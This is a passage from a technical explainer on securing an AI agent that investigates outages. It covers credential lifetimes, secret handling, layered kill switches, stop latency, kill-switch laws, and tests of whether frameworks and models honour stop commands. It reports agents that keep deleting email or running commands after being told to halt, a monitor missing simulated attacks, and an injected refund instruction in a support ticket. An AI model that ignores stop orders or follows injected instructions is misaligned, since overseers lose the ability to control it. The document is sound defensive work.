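If a credential leaks, its lifetime limits how long the leaked copy is useful. Suppose a credential lasts for time *L*, leaks at a random moment during that time, and is never revoked. The chance that the copy still works at time *t* after the leak is 1 − *t*/*L*, or zero once *t* exceeds *L*.

| | 15-minute credential | 90-day credential |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average time a leaked copy keeps working | 7.5 minutes | 45 days |
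| Chance it works after 5 minutes | 67% | over 99.99% |
| Chance it works after an hour | 0% | 99.95% |
| Chance it works after a week | 0% | 92% |

Short-lived credentials protect well against copies that sit in a log or a model provider's records until someone finds them, but they do little against an attacker who is already waiting for the key, because a script can delete every disk in an account within minutes. An intruder who stays in the container can also collect each new credential as it arrives. Ganesan proposes binding each token to a private key in secure hardware, so that a copied token is useless elsewhere, but has not yet built a full implementation.

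Engineers can't replace a password every 15 minutes by hand. Workload identity automates the work by letting a program prove which program it is instead of presenting a stored password. In the retailer's cluster, it would work as follows:

1. Kubernetes gives the proxy's pod a signed token that states its namespace and account name and soon expires.
2. The proxy sends this token to the cloud provider.
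3. The provider verifies the signature and looks up which role the retailer has assigned to that account.
4. The provider returns a temporary credential for the role, and the proxy requests a new one before it expires.

The identity should belong to the proxy, because if the agent's container held it, a script running there could make the same exchange. Kubernetes normally places a token for its own API in every pod, so the retailer should switch that off for the agent's pod. Penligent's *Securing AI SRE Agents With Credential Proxies and Sandboxes* does this in its sample configuration. The proxy can add the Kubernetes token to the agent's requests, just as it adds the cloud token.

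The retailer can also limit a credential to one task. At the start of an investigation, the proxy could request a credential with read access to only the checkout disk, and drop it when the investigation ends. A leaked copy would then be limited in scope as well as duration. But a fault in the cloud provider's identity service would leave the agent without access, possibly during the outage it was meant to investigate.

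Many services still issue only long-lived keys. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on static keys or personal tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. If the retailer's chat service or model provider issues only long-lived keys, injecting the key outside the agent matters most for that service, because expiry won't limit the damage from a leak.

Caches and running sandboxes can also hold credentials that have expired or been replaced. Docker's proxy caches fetched credentials for 55 minutes by default, so a 15-minute token would be expired for most of that time unless the operator changed the setting. When an operator replaces a secret in OpenAI's vault, sandboxes already running keep the old one. Deleting a secret from the vault doesn't revoke it with the service that issued it, so the retailer has to do that separately.

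### Ignore files and environment variables

Some developers try to keep secrets from agents by listing credential files in .claudeignore, .cursorignore or .geminiignore. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* explains that these lists affect only the files an agent reads on its own initiative. They don't stop a developer's code from loading a key into the system prompt or a tool description.

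An ignore file also applies only to tools designed to follow it. Shell commands can still open the listed files because the operating system doesn't apply the list. According to Claude Code's documentation, its sandbox can block shell commands from reading a file, but not Claude Code's own file-reading tool, which follows separate permission rules. By default, sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, including credential files. Ignore files still help prevent accidental reading, but a file that the agent must never read should not be in its container.

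Environment variables cause a similar problem. Auth0 recommends them as one place to keep keys, and considers a key safe on the same machine as the agent, or even in the same process, provided it never enters the model's context. That may be true of an agent with a few fixed tools, but the outage agent can run shell commands, and one command can print every variable in its environment. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can read a secret placed in the environment, even if the secret came from a secrets manager.

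According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex in the cloud makes secrets available only to set-up scripts and removes them before the agent starts. Ordinary environment variables stay for the whole task, so the agent can access a key entered as one by mistake. A set-up script can also write a secret to a file, and Codex may keep the container's state for up to 12 hours, so the script should delete any such file before it finishes. This method suits a password for downloading packages, which the agent doesn't need after set-up, but it wouldn't suit the cloud token, which the outage agent needs throughout its work.

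### Withholding or scrubbing

Auth0 argues that an agent can't reveal a secret it never had, so the model should decide what to do and ordinary code should fetch the key and do it. Telling the model "never reveal this token" is no substitute. On this view, scrubbing is the wrong remedy because it removes secrets only after they reach the agent's output, and the tests of scanners showed that detection misses some. A team with a scrubber may also feel less pressure to take secrets away from the agent.

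Belt replies that nobody gave his agent most of the secrets it encounters. He tests networks for weaknesses with the owner's permission, and the agent finds passwords in the output it needs to choose its next step. His software replaces each password with a stable placeholder before the model receives the text. An agent that handles outages should encounter fewer passwords because it isn't looking for them, but Penligent lists logs, configuration, crash dumps and environment variables as places where an infrastructure agent will find them.

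Three cases from the retailer's cluster test the two positions.

Kubernetes keeps passwords in objects called Secrets. If the outage agent requests one, the reply contains the password, merely encoded in Base64. Withholding works well here: the retailer leaves the permission to read Secrets out of the agent's role, and the proxy's policy has no rule for that path. The role must also exclude permission to list Secrets, because a list includes their contents. The agent can still diagnose a missing Secret, since Kubernetes reports that fault in the pod's status. However, withholding Secrets doesn't protect a password that an engineer may have typed directly into a pod definition, because the agent can read those definitions.

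When the checkout service crashes, it saves a copy of its memory for engineers to examine. This crash dump probably contains the database password and may contain customers' login tokens, even if the agent has no credentials of its own. Scrubbing is also weak protection, because a dump is not ordinary text. Some programs store each character in two bytes, for example, and a pattern written for plain text would miss a password stored that way. The retailer should keep the dump away from the agent and have a tool outside the container return only the function names and line numbers from the moment of the crash. If a whole dump has already reached the model provider, the safe course is to rotate every credential the service was using.

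**A connection string in a stack trace.** A stack trace lists the functions that were running when an error occurred. The checkout service's error message includes the address it used to reach its database:

`postgres://checkout:PASSWORD@db.shop.example/orders`

The agent needs this line because a wrong hostname or database name could be causing the outage. Withholding the trace would remove the best evidence, so here the retailer does need a scrubber to replace the password and leave the rest. Engineers can then change the service to keep the password out of its error messages. They can also give the service database logins that expire quickly, so any copy the scrubber misses is soon useless.

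Auth0's rule is right for credentials the agent is given, and the retailer should apply it first because it doesn't depend on recognising a secret. It also leaves less for the scrubber to catch. Belt found that almost every tool he used printed the credential he had given it, but a tool given a dummy can't expose the real one. The rule doesn't cover secrets in stack traces, which an agent that investigates faults will read often.

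## What a kill switch must stop, how fast, and on whose authority

The egress proxy holds the outage agent's credentials, so an engineer can revoke the agent's access by changing one setting in the proxy. That setting can be one layer of a kill switch, which must prevent further side effects even if the model doesn't follow an instruction to stop.

### Controls that resemble a kill switch

An approval step holds one kind of action until a person agrees to it, but the agent can still do anything that needs no approval. A spending limit ends a run that has used too many tokens or too much money. This helps against endless loops, but not against cheap, destructive actions such as deleting a disk. A circuit breaker stops the agent automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold, such as ten refused requests in a minute. It reacts faster than a person, but only to conditions that engineers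 anticipated. The retailer can connect a circuit breaker to the same stop mechanism its engineers use.

Telling the model to stop is much weaker. According to Open Legal Blog Archive (2026), Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, typed "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW" while an agent was deleting her email. The agent, which had also ignored a confirmation step, carried on and had deleted hundreds of emails by the time she reached her computer and killed the process.

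A typed order is more text in the model's context, and the next section covers tests of how agents respond to such orders. A confirmation step that only the model enforces is no stronger than a typed order, so the harness or the proxy has to block the action until a person approves it.

### Six layers and what survives each

A stop button may stop the model from producing text while other software continues to act on text it produced earlier. In an example from tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, a user clicks Stop and the screen confirms it. By then the agent has sent two emails, scheduled a meeting and opened a pull request against the wrong branch, and a chat message is still on its way.

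*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies control these places, and a halt at any one of them leaves something running elsewhere or leaves earlier effects in place. The retailer can't switch off its model provider's servers, so it needs places to halt the agent that it controls. The times below assume Kubernetes defaults and the retailer's proxy.

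| Layer | What it stops | What survives | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the process | The harness and its scripts | Operations that other servers have accepted | Up to 30 seconds |
| Prevent restart | Replacement copies | Copies running elsewhere | Seconds |
| Freeze queued work | Tasks that haven't started | Tasks in progress | Seconds to minutes |
| Revoke credentials | New authorised requests | Operations in progress; some tokens until they expire | The next request at the proxy; elsewhere, up to the token's lifetime |
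| Cut the network | New connections from the container | Possibly connections already open | Seconds |
| Cut access to the model | The model's next decision | Scripts already running | The next call to the model |

To end a pod, Kubernetes signals the main process in each container to finish, then kills any process still running when the grace period ends. The grace period is 30 seconds unless the pod's configuration sets another. A harness that ignores the signal, or tries to complete its task first, can keep acting for the whole grace period. An engineer can shorten the period to one second when deleting the pod. Forcing an immediate deletion is riskier because Kubernetes then removes the pod from its records without waiting for confirmation that it has stopped, so the agent may still be running after kubectl stops listing it.

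Deleting the pod may also restart the agent. The retailer runs the agent under a Deployment, a Kubernetes object that specifies how many copies should exist, and a controller replaces any copy that disappears. The engineer should instead set the number of copies to zero, which removes the pod and prevents a replacement. If the company uses a tool that keeps the cluster in line with a stored configuration, that tool may set the number back to one, so the engineer has to suspend it too. A scheduled job has its own suspend setting, which prevents future runs but doesn't stop one in progress.

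Work that the agent has handed to other software can continue after the agent stops. Rule 5 of the retailer's policy lets the agent restart the checkout service with a single PATCH request. The request takes a fraction of a second, but Kubernetes may then spend several minutes replacing the service's pods, even if the agent is no longer running. An engineer has to pause that rollout with a separate command. For every change the agent may make, the retailer should note in advance how to cancel it and whether anyone can undo it. Engineers should also freeze alerts waiting to start new investigations, but keep them because they may help explain what happened.

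Revoking credentials is quick when the proxy adds them, since it can leave them out of the next request. Kubernetes checks permissions at every request, so removing the agent's role also takes effect quickly. Other services may check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has revoked it, so a revoked token keeps working there until it expires. Engineers have to separately rotate any password the agent found in a log, because revoking the agent's own credentials doesn't change it.

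An engineer can cut the network by removing the rule that lets the container reach the proxy. In Kubernetes, whether a new policy closes open connections depends on the cluster's network software, so a long-running connection may outlive the change. The retailer's proxy should close old connections as part of the stop, as the proxy in *Avalon-M1* does when a policy changes.

A script that the model has already written can keep running after the model provider is blocked. For example, a script that restarts 40 services in turn needs no further calls to the model. Some harnesses would also treat the block as an ordinary outage and switch to a second provider, so the block has to cover every provider the harness can use.

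The outage agent reaches all five of its destinations through the proxy, so one command to the proxy can withhold credentials, cut traffic and block access to the model. The engineer should give that command first, then scale the agent to zero copies, then look for work still in progress. If the proxy doesn't respond, the cluster's network policy can also cut the agent off. Engineers must be able to reach both controls when the company's chat or login system is down, and the agent's role must not let it change either control.

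### Counting the actions after the order

Stop latency is the time from the order to stop until the agent's last side effect. If agents act at a steady rate,

actions after the order = agents × actions per second × stop latency.

Suppose eight agents each act once every 4 seconds, or two actions per second altogether.

| What stops the agents | Stop latency | Actions after the order |
|---|---:|---:|
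| A gateway blocks their requests | 10 seconds | 20 |
| Kubernetes kills them when the default grace period ends | 30 seconds | 60 |
| Their 15-minute credentials expire | 900 seconds | 1,800 |

The last row assumes that the agents received their credentials just before the order. If the order came at a random moment, they could take 900 actions on average. If the agents can renew their credentials, expiry won't stop them.

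The retailer can also reduce the other two terms in the formula. If the proxy limits each agent to one change per minute, eight agents can make only 120 changes in 15 minutes, even if nothing else stops them. The limit wouldn't slow their reading, which makes up most of an investigation. But the formula doesn't measure how much damage each action does, and a single request can delete a disk.

The retailer should measure stop latency for every route by which an agent can cause side effects. Each route closes when the first layer that covers it takes effect, and the overall stop latency is the time the slowest route takes to close. For example, if the proxy blocks the agents' requests after 10 seconds but a rollout that one of them started runs until an engineer pauses it at 4 minutes, the overall stop latency is 4 minutes.

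The delay before someone orders a shutdown can matter more than how long the shutdown takes. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the procedure OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face incident. Software monitors the agents' reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger, and staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. At two actions per second, the eight agents could take 3,600 actions in that time. OpenAI says its goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, which would amount to a circuit breaker.

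OpenAI's rule still has a useful default, which is to stop the activity if the responders can't decide. Many approval systems instead let an agent continue until someone is sure something is wrong.

### Halt, pause, read-only or redirect

Suppose the retailer has another agent converting its orders database to a new format in 100 batches, and an engineer halts it after 60. If the agent was building a converted copy while the checkout service used the original, no customer notices, and engineers can resume the work or discard the copy. If it was converting the original in place, the service must now read both formats, and orders may fail until someone finishes or reverses the migration. If the whole migration was one database transaction, the database undoes it automatically, although this can take a long time on a large table.

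Engineers in older industries have the same problem. Perez notes that stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the release its operators wanted to prevent, so they shut it down in a planned order. He cites IEC 60204-1, a standard for industrial machinery that defines three kinds of stop. One cuts the power immediately, one brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and one brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on. An operator stopping an agent can likewise choose how much to leave running.

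| Response | What the agent can still do | Suitable when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Nothing | An outsider may control the agent, or the cause is unknown | Unfinished work |
| Pause | Nothing until someone resumes it | The alarm may be false | Information goes out of date; databases may stay locked |
| Read-only mode | Read data and report | The agent made a bad change but its diagnosis is useful | Data can still leak through requests and reports |
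| Redirection | Continue by a permitted route | The agent is pursuing its task too aggressively | The agent may look for another way round |

The retailer can pause its outage agent by having the proxy refuse all the agent's requests while the container keeps running. This preserves the files and memory that investigators may want. If someone resumes the agent an hour later, its context will still describe the cluster as it was before the pause, so the agent should repeat its checks before changing anything. If a planted instruction caused the problem, it will still be in the context too, so engineers should start a new run instead of resuming the old one.

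According to the Finnish technology site ETN, the security company Check Point recommends stopping an agent immediately and automatically if an outsider hijacks it, but redirecting an agent that oversteps. Check Point considers overstepping far more common. To redirect an agent, it favours software that compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and suggests a safe alternative.

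In Check Point's own research experiments, which did not test a commercial product, suggesting a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking the action, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no security controls. But the case for redirection depends on the operator knowing which kind of problem it has. In the first minutes of an incident the operator usually doesn't, and a hijacked agent may accept the alternative and then continue the attack. The retailer should therefore halt or pause the agent first and consider redirection once engineers have found the cause.

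Check Point's warning about overuse is harder to dismiss, because people start looking for ways around security tools that interrupt useful work too often. Migrations that are safe to interrupt reduce this risk, since a mistaken stop then does little harm. The agent should work in small steps, record each completed step, and keep the old data until the new format is in use.

### Knowing which agent to stop

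Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, agrees that companies need a way to stop agents but thinks they're focusing on the easy part. "The hard part isn't stopping an agent – it's knowing which one to stop", he told Cybernews in *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. He adds that the operator has to do it in time and prove afterwards what the agent did.

Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring support him. According to Axios, the company ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks that it had designed. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. A fast kill switch would not have stopped the attacks that nobody noticed.

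If the retailer's eight agents share one identity, the proxy's log shows that an agent tried to read stored secrets but not which one. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends listing all agents and giving each workload its own identity, so that an operator can revoke one without affecting the rest. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, suggests sending agents' requests through a gateway that checks for sudden bursts of calls, unusually large downloads and repeated refusals. The retailer already has the gateway and could add a separate identity for each investigation.

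An operator can also act without knowing which agent is responsible. Suppose a mistaken stop costs *C*, and letting a harmful run continue costs *H*. If *p* is the probability that a run is harmful, stopping it is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If a mistaken stop costs $200 and a harmful run costs $20,000 (both figures are invented), the threshold is about 1%. If the engineers know that one of the eight agents is harmful but not which, each has a 12.5% chance of being the harmful one, so the engineers should stop all eight. For an agent in the middle of taking customers' payments, a mistaken stop might cost $5,000, which raises the threshold to 20%.

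Sometimes the target of an attack can stop it without identifying the agent. Hugging Face detected and ended the July intrusion before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. The retailer could similarly lock the disk that an unknown agent is trying to delete, then look for the agent.

Because Parnes demands proof afterwards, engineers should cut the agent's access first, then copy any files they need, and only then delete the pod, since deleting it also deletes the files inside. The proxy's log may be the only complete record of what the agent sent.

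### Products from MuleSoft and CrowdStrike

MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which it says lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or a whole customer account. When an agent is stopped, MuleSoft's proxies reject its calls to the model, and other agents reject requests from it. According to MuleSoft, a single Restore command returns the agent to its exact state before the stop, with no manual data repair, and the product keeps a tamper-evident record of who intervened.

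Restoring the agent's state is different from restoring the systems it changed. MuleSoft's claim might hold for the agent's session even if the orders database stays half-converted. MuleSoft is still right that reversible stops make operators less hesitant, because reversibility lowers *C*.

CrowdStrike says its AI Kill Switch lets a security team terminate an agent where it runs, prevent it from restarting and cut its access to the company network. MuleSoft's product concentrates instead on traffic to the model and between agents. In their descriptions, neither company explains how to cancel a cloud operation that the agent has already started or gives a measured stop latency, so a buyer would have to test both.

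Most companies seem to lack a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. In a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% had none, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. Kiteworks sells security software, and the 79% includes both companies with no stop mechanism and companies that have never tested theirs.

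### Who may give the order

A stop mechanism also needs someone with the authority to use it. Perez asks four questions about any such mechanism: what it can physically stop, who may use it, what evidence justifies using it, and whose judgment of that evidence counts.

The retailer should make a particular engineer responsible for stopping the agent on every shift, because people may not act even when everyone has permission. In February 2026, a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone could have used, and he died ten days later. The engineer should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager, and the company should state in advance that it won't blame anyone for a reasonable mistake. Restarting the agent can require a second person, because a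 delay then does less harm.

Perez also studied who stops harmful AI in practice. He used two language models to classify 1,400 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or 80%. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system, and the rest came from companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers.

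In 632 of the cases without a stop, Perez concluded that a stop was possible but lacked either legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or technology (126). Among the 35 cases that involved autonomous systems, technology was missing in 30. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots, so they are weak evidence that the retailer should worry more about mechanisms than about authority.

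The count has other weaknesses. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez gives no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps. He classified most harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which accounts for part of the large legal share. A database of harms also tends to omit agents that someone stopped before they did damage, so the 80% isn't an estimate of how often kill switches fail.

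### The law in Europe, Washington and California

Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined, seven contain a binding duty or power to stop AI, and only three of those (from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam) apply to a system in operation. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to let human overseers interrupt high-risk systems with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves the system in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and it gives no public authority the power to press the button.

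The EU has postponed these duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). An agent that investigates faults in an online shop probably falls outside the high-risk categories, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 is still a reasonable design standard for it, if the retailer defines a safe state for each task.

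In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would give the federal government the most direct power. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, developers of the largest commercial systems would have to remain able to refuse new requests, block accounts, reduce computing power, disable individual capabilities and shut a model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order these measures after an incident, for example if a system sabotaged a shutdown instruction or its unintended conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, and the developer would carry it out.

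The bill was still in a House committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January. As introduced, it covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. It therefore might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

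Other bills take different approaches:

- The AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models but leave the companies to operate it. Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track it on 16 September, objecting that it might cover ordinary software such as search engines and medical tools, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). ITPro reports that a House member introduced a bill of the same name on 24 September.
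- The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it in July. One of them outlined changes on 19 November but had not published the revised text a week later, Broadband Breakfast reports.
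- The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for controlling agents. It's the closest of these bills to the retailer's problem, because its guidelines would address organisations that use agents as well as those that build them.

California has so far only sought recommendations on kill switches. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to propose changes to state law. The order didn't require companies to install a kill switch. Two years earlier, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

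The experts now recommend that developers demonstrate this ability, and that state officials have the power to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to act, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that an order would take effect immediately, before any court review, but officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The recommendations aren't binding until the legislature acts, and its members can't introduce new bills until 7 December.

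These proposals mostly concern the companies that build models, but an order to one of those companies could stop the retailer's agent without warning. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Perez says the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and didn't restore Fable 5 worldwide until 1 July.

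The retailer should therefore make sure its engineers can investigate an outage without the agent. It could also arrange a second model provider, but would then have to add that provider to the connections the kill switch cuts.

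## Whether stop commands work: tests of agent software and of agents

Many companies build their agents on a framework, a software library that supplies the agent loop, connections to tools, and controls for pausing or cancelling a run. If the retailer did this, its engineers could use a few lines of code to make a restart wait for approval, cancel an investigation or set a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks and found failures in all of them. The paper is a preprint whose sole author also designed the remedy it recommends, so the work needs independent replication.

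### Four requirements for a stop command

Khan tested the frameworks against four requirements:

1. While a run waits for approval, none of its controlled actions takes effect.
2. An action that a person rejects never takes effect.
3. When a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. Once the software reports a cancellation or timeout, no further action from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect when the agent's software can no longer take it back, for example when it hands an email over for delivery. The requirements cover only the actions an operator has chosen to control, so the outage agent could keep reading logs while a restart waited for approval. They also don't require anyone to undo an action that has already taken effect.

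No framework's maintainers promise all four in writing. Khan inferred them from the names of the controls, the documentation and advice to developers. LangGraph's documentation, for instance, describes pausing the whole workflow, and its main examples are risky actions such as sending email. An engineer who clicks "reject" needs to know whether the action happened, even if maintainers could fairly call some of the failures design choices.

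### Testing frameworks without a model

Each of Khan's tests was a small program, with no language model, that followed a fixed plan inside one of the frameworks. Any failure therefore came from the framework and not from a model's choices. The program logged each action that took effect, and Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure.

| Framework | Parallel action ran during an approval pause | Action ran twice after a resume | Action took effect after cancellation | Action took effect after the time limit |
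|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a separate thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, in a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, in a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, in a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before an action | No result | Yes | Yes |

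The failure during approval is the most serious. Suppose the outage agent requests two actions in one turn: restarting the checkout service, which needs approval, and posting "Restarting checkout, ignore its alerts for ten minutes" to the chat channel. The framework starts both in parallel, but the approval step suspends only the restart, so the message goes out immediately. If the engineer then rejects the restart, colleagues are ignoring alerts from a service that nobody is repairing.

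A quicker decision wouldn't help, because the parallel action finishes before the framework lets anyone respond. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the approval step took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the approval step on the same branch did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step. An engineer can therefore hold a risky action by placing the approval directly before it on the same branch. Every other change the agent might request in the same turn needs its own approval, or the harness has to run changes one at a time.

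Both versions of LangGraph restart an interrupted step from its beginning, so actions the step had already taken run twice. If a step posts a message and then asks for approval, it posts the message again when the run resumes. Three other frameworks avoid this by saving completed work.

Whether cancellation stops a tool often depends on how the tool runs, which an operator would never see. Python can interrupt a tool written to yield control while it waits, but not one running in a separate thread. In the second case, the caller receives confirmation of the cancellation, but the tool still finishes its work. In LangGraph.js, even a tool that yields control kept running after it was cancelled.

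The frameworks differ most on time limits. OpenAI's doesn't allow its built-in limit to be set on a tool it can't interrupt, which is inconvenient but safe. CrewAI waits for the tool to finish, lets the action take effect, and only then reports that time ran out. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan tested the usual workaround of setting one in the surrounding program.

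Moving to sturdier workflow software solves only part of this. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which records each completed step so a workflow can resume after a crash. Temporal didn't repeat finished actions, but a parallel action still ran during an approval pause. A cancelled tool stopped only if it regularly reported back to Temporal, because Temporal delivers the cancellation in its reply. The retailer should make any long-running tool report back regularly.

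### How often models trigger the approval failure

The approval failure can occur only when a model requests a risky action and another action in the same turn. Khan gave five models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted how often they did this. GPT-4o had the highest average, 14%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4%. Rates varied widely between tasks. On a clean-up task, GPT-4o did this in 75% of its runs and Llama 3.3 70B in 90%. The same Llama model almost never did so when Khan accessed it through a different service, so the choice of service can change the result.

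Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause trouble. In 215 of 1,200 runs (18%), the risky action took effect during the approval pause.

| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

Every run in which a model produced the triggering plan ended in a failure, because Khan had put the approval step on one branch of the workflow and the risky action on another. The test therefore measures how often models trigger a fault already in the program. Placing the approval on the same branch as the action would have prevented these failures, but not the false chat message in the restart example.

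The 18% also does not apply to ordinary work. On an independent benchmark of customer-service tasks, Khan found 71 turns in which a model requested a risky action, and none of them also included a harmless lookup. Models mostly gathered information first and then made changes one by one. But GPT-4o requested two risky actions together in nine of its 52 turns with a risky action. When Khan wrote tasks that called for two changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. An outage agent that restarts a service and announces the restart does this kind of task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the retailer should test the model it uses.

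Khan also found 13 public reports of similar failures from users of these frameworks. Six were about repeated work after a resume, five about parallel approvals, and two about cancellation. None described a parallel action that took effect while someone was deciding. So far the evidence for that failure comes from tests, though operators may not notice when it happens.

### A gate outside the framework

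Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a small program that runs separately from the framework. Before a tool changes anything, it sends SoundGate the run's identity, a name for the action, and whether the action needs approval. The tool proceeds only if SoundGate releases the action.

If an action needs approval, the gate holds it until someone decides, and a rejection is permanent. The gate refuses an action if it has already released one with the same name in the same run. After a cancellation, it refuses all further requests from that run, including those from a thread that the framework failed to stop. The framework can still start actions at the wrong moment, but they can't take effect unless the gate releases them.

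With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs failed. Khan also tested the gate by planting an instruction in a support ticket to issue a refund. Four models read the ticket 100 times each and produced the triggering plan in 121 of the 400 runs. The refund went through during the pause in all 121 runs without the gate and in none with it. However, the gate doesn't detect prompt injection and would release the refund if a careless operator approved it.

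The gate itself adds little delay. In 20 customer-service episodes that typically lasted about 37 seconds, it released all 20 legitimate changes, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds and a maximum of 3.3 milliseconds. The test approved every change automatically, so these figures exclude the time a person takes to decide, which would be far longer.

Khan applied formal verification to the gate's core logic, checking every state that a mathematical model of the program can reach. He then compared the real program with the model over 12 million operations and found no differences. Along the way, this work and random testing exposed two faults, one of which could have released the same action twice. This is good evidence that the gate's logic is sound, but it doesn't cover how a company connects its tools to the gate.

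That connection is the main weakness. Every side effect has to pass through the gate, so if a developer forgets to connect one tool, its actions bypass all four requirements. Khan addresses this with network rules that let the tools reach only the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error. The rules don't cover effects that travel through shared files or memory, which the operating system has to restrict separately.

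The retailer already has most of this arrangement, since its agent's container can reach only the egress proxy. It could add the gate's checks to the proxy, which would then hold each restart request until an engineer approved it. To identify repeated restarts, the harness should assign each restart a name within the investigation, such as "first restart of checkout", and keep that name when a step runs again. A fingerprint of the request would not work, because kubectl puts the current time in each restart request, so a repeat would look like a new action.

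An approval can also go out of date. An engineer might approve a restart just as a colleague stops the agent. SoundGate blocks the restart because cancellation overrides approval. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a similar gate, where an approval only changes the recorded state and the gate checks the action against its rules again before releasing it. The retailer could use such a check to confirm that the checkout service is still failing before the agent restarts it.

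If the gate crashes, tools connected to it must not run, so that the system fails closed. A held action can wait forever if nobody approves or rejects it. Khan tested a timer that rejects an action after a set period. This suits an agent that handles outages, because without it someone could approve a restart hours after the fault has gone. The gate can't recall an action it has released, so an engineer would still have to pause a rollout that had begun.

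### Asking an agent to stop

Some stop commands are only messages to the model, unlike a framework's cancel button, which is meant to act on software. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, proposes a standard line of text that a server can include in its output to ask an agent to halt. Like robots.txt, the file a website uses to ask search engines to stay away from certain pages, it depends on voluntary compliance.

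In one experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ran a series of commands to check a server's health. After the first or second command, a request to halt appeared in either the command's output or a conversation message. Neither model stopped in any of the 40 trials. They never mentioned the request when it was in the output. They always mentioned it when it was in a message, but still ran the remaining commands, about 2.5 on average.

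Other models behaved differently. On the same server, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials. Munirathinam then gave six models a simulated task and compared asking them to stop with having the harness stop them.

| | Request to the model | Enforcement by the harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trials in which the agent stopped | 28 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Actions after the halt | 195 | 0 |

Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28 voluntary stops. The other five models stopped in only eight of their 100 trials.

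The harness scored perfectly because ordinary code searched each tool result for the halt text and ended the loop as soon as it found it, so the model never got another turn. A different model could not have changed the outcome. Tests with these six models exposed no faults in the code, even when the models requested several actions at once. The code also never stopped a run by mistake in 60 trials without a halt request.

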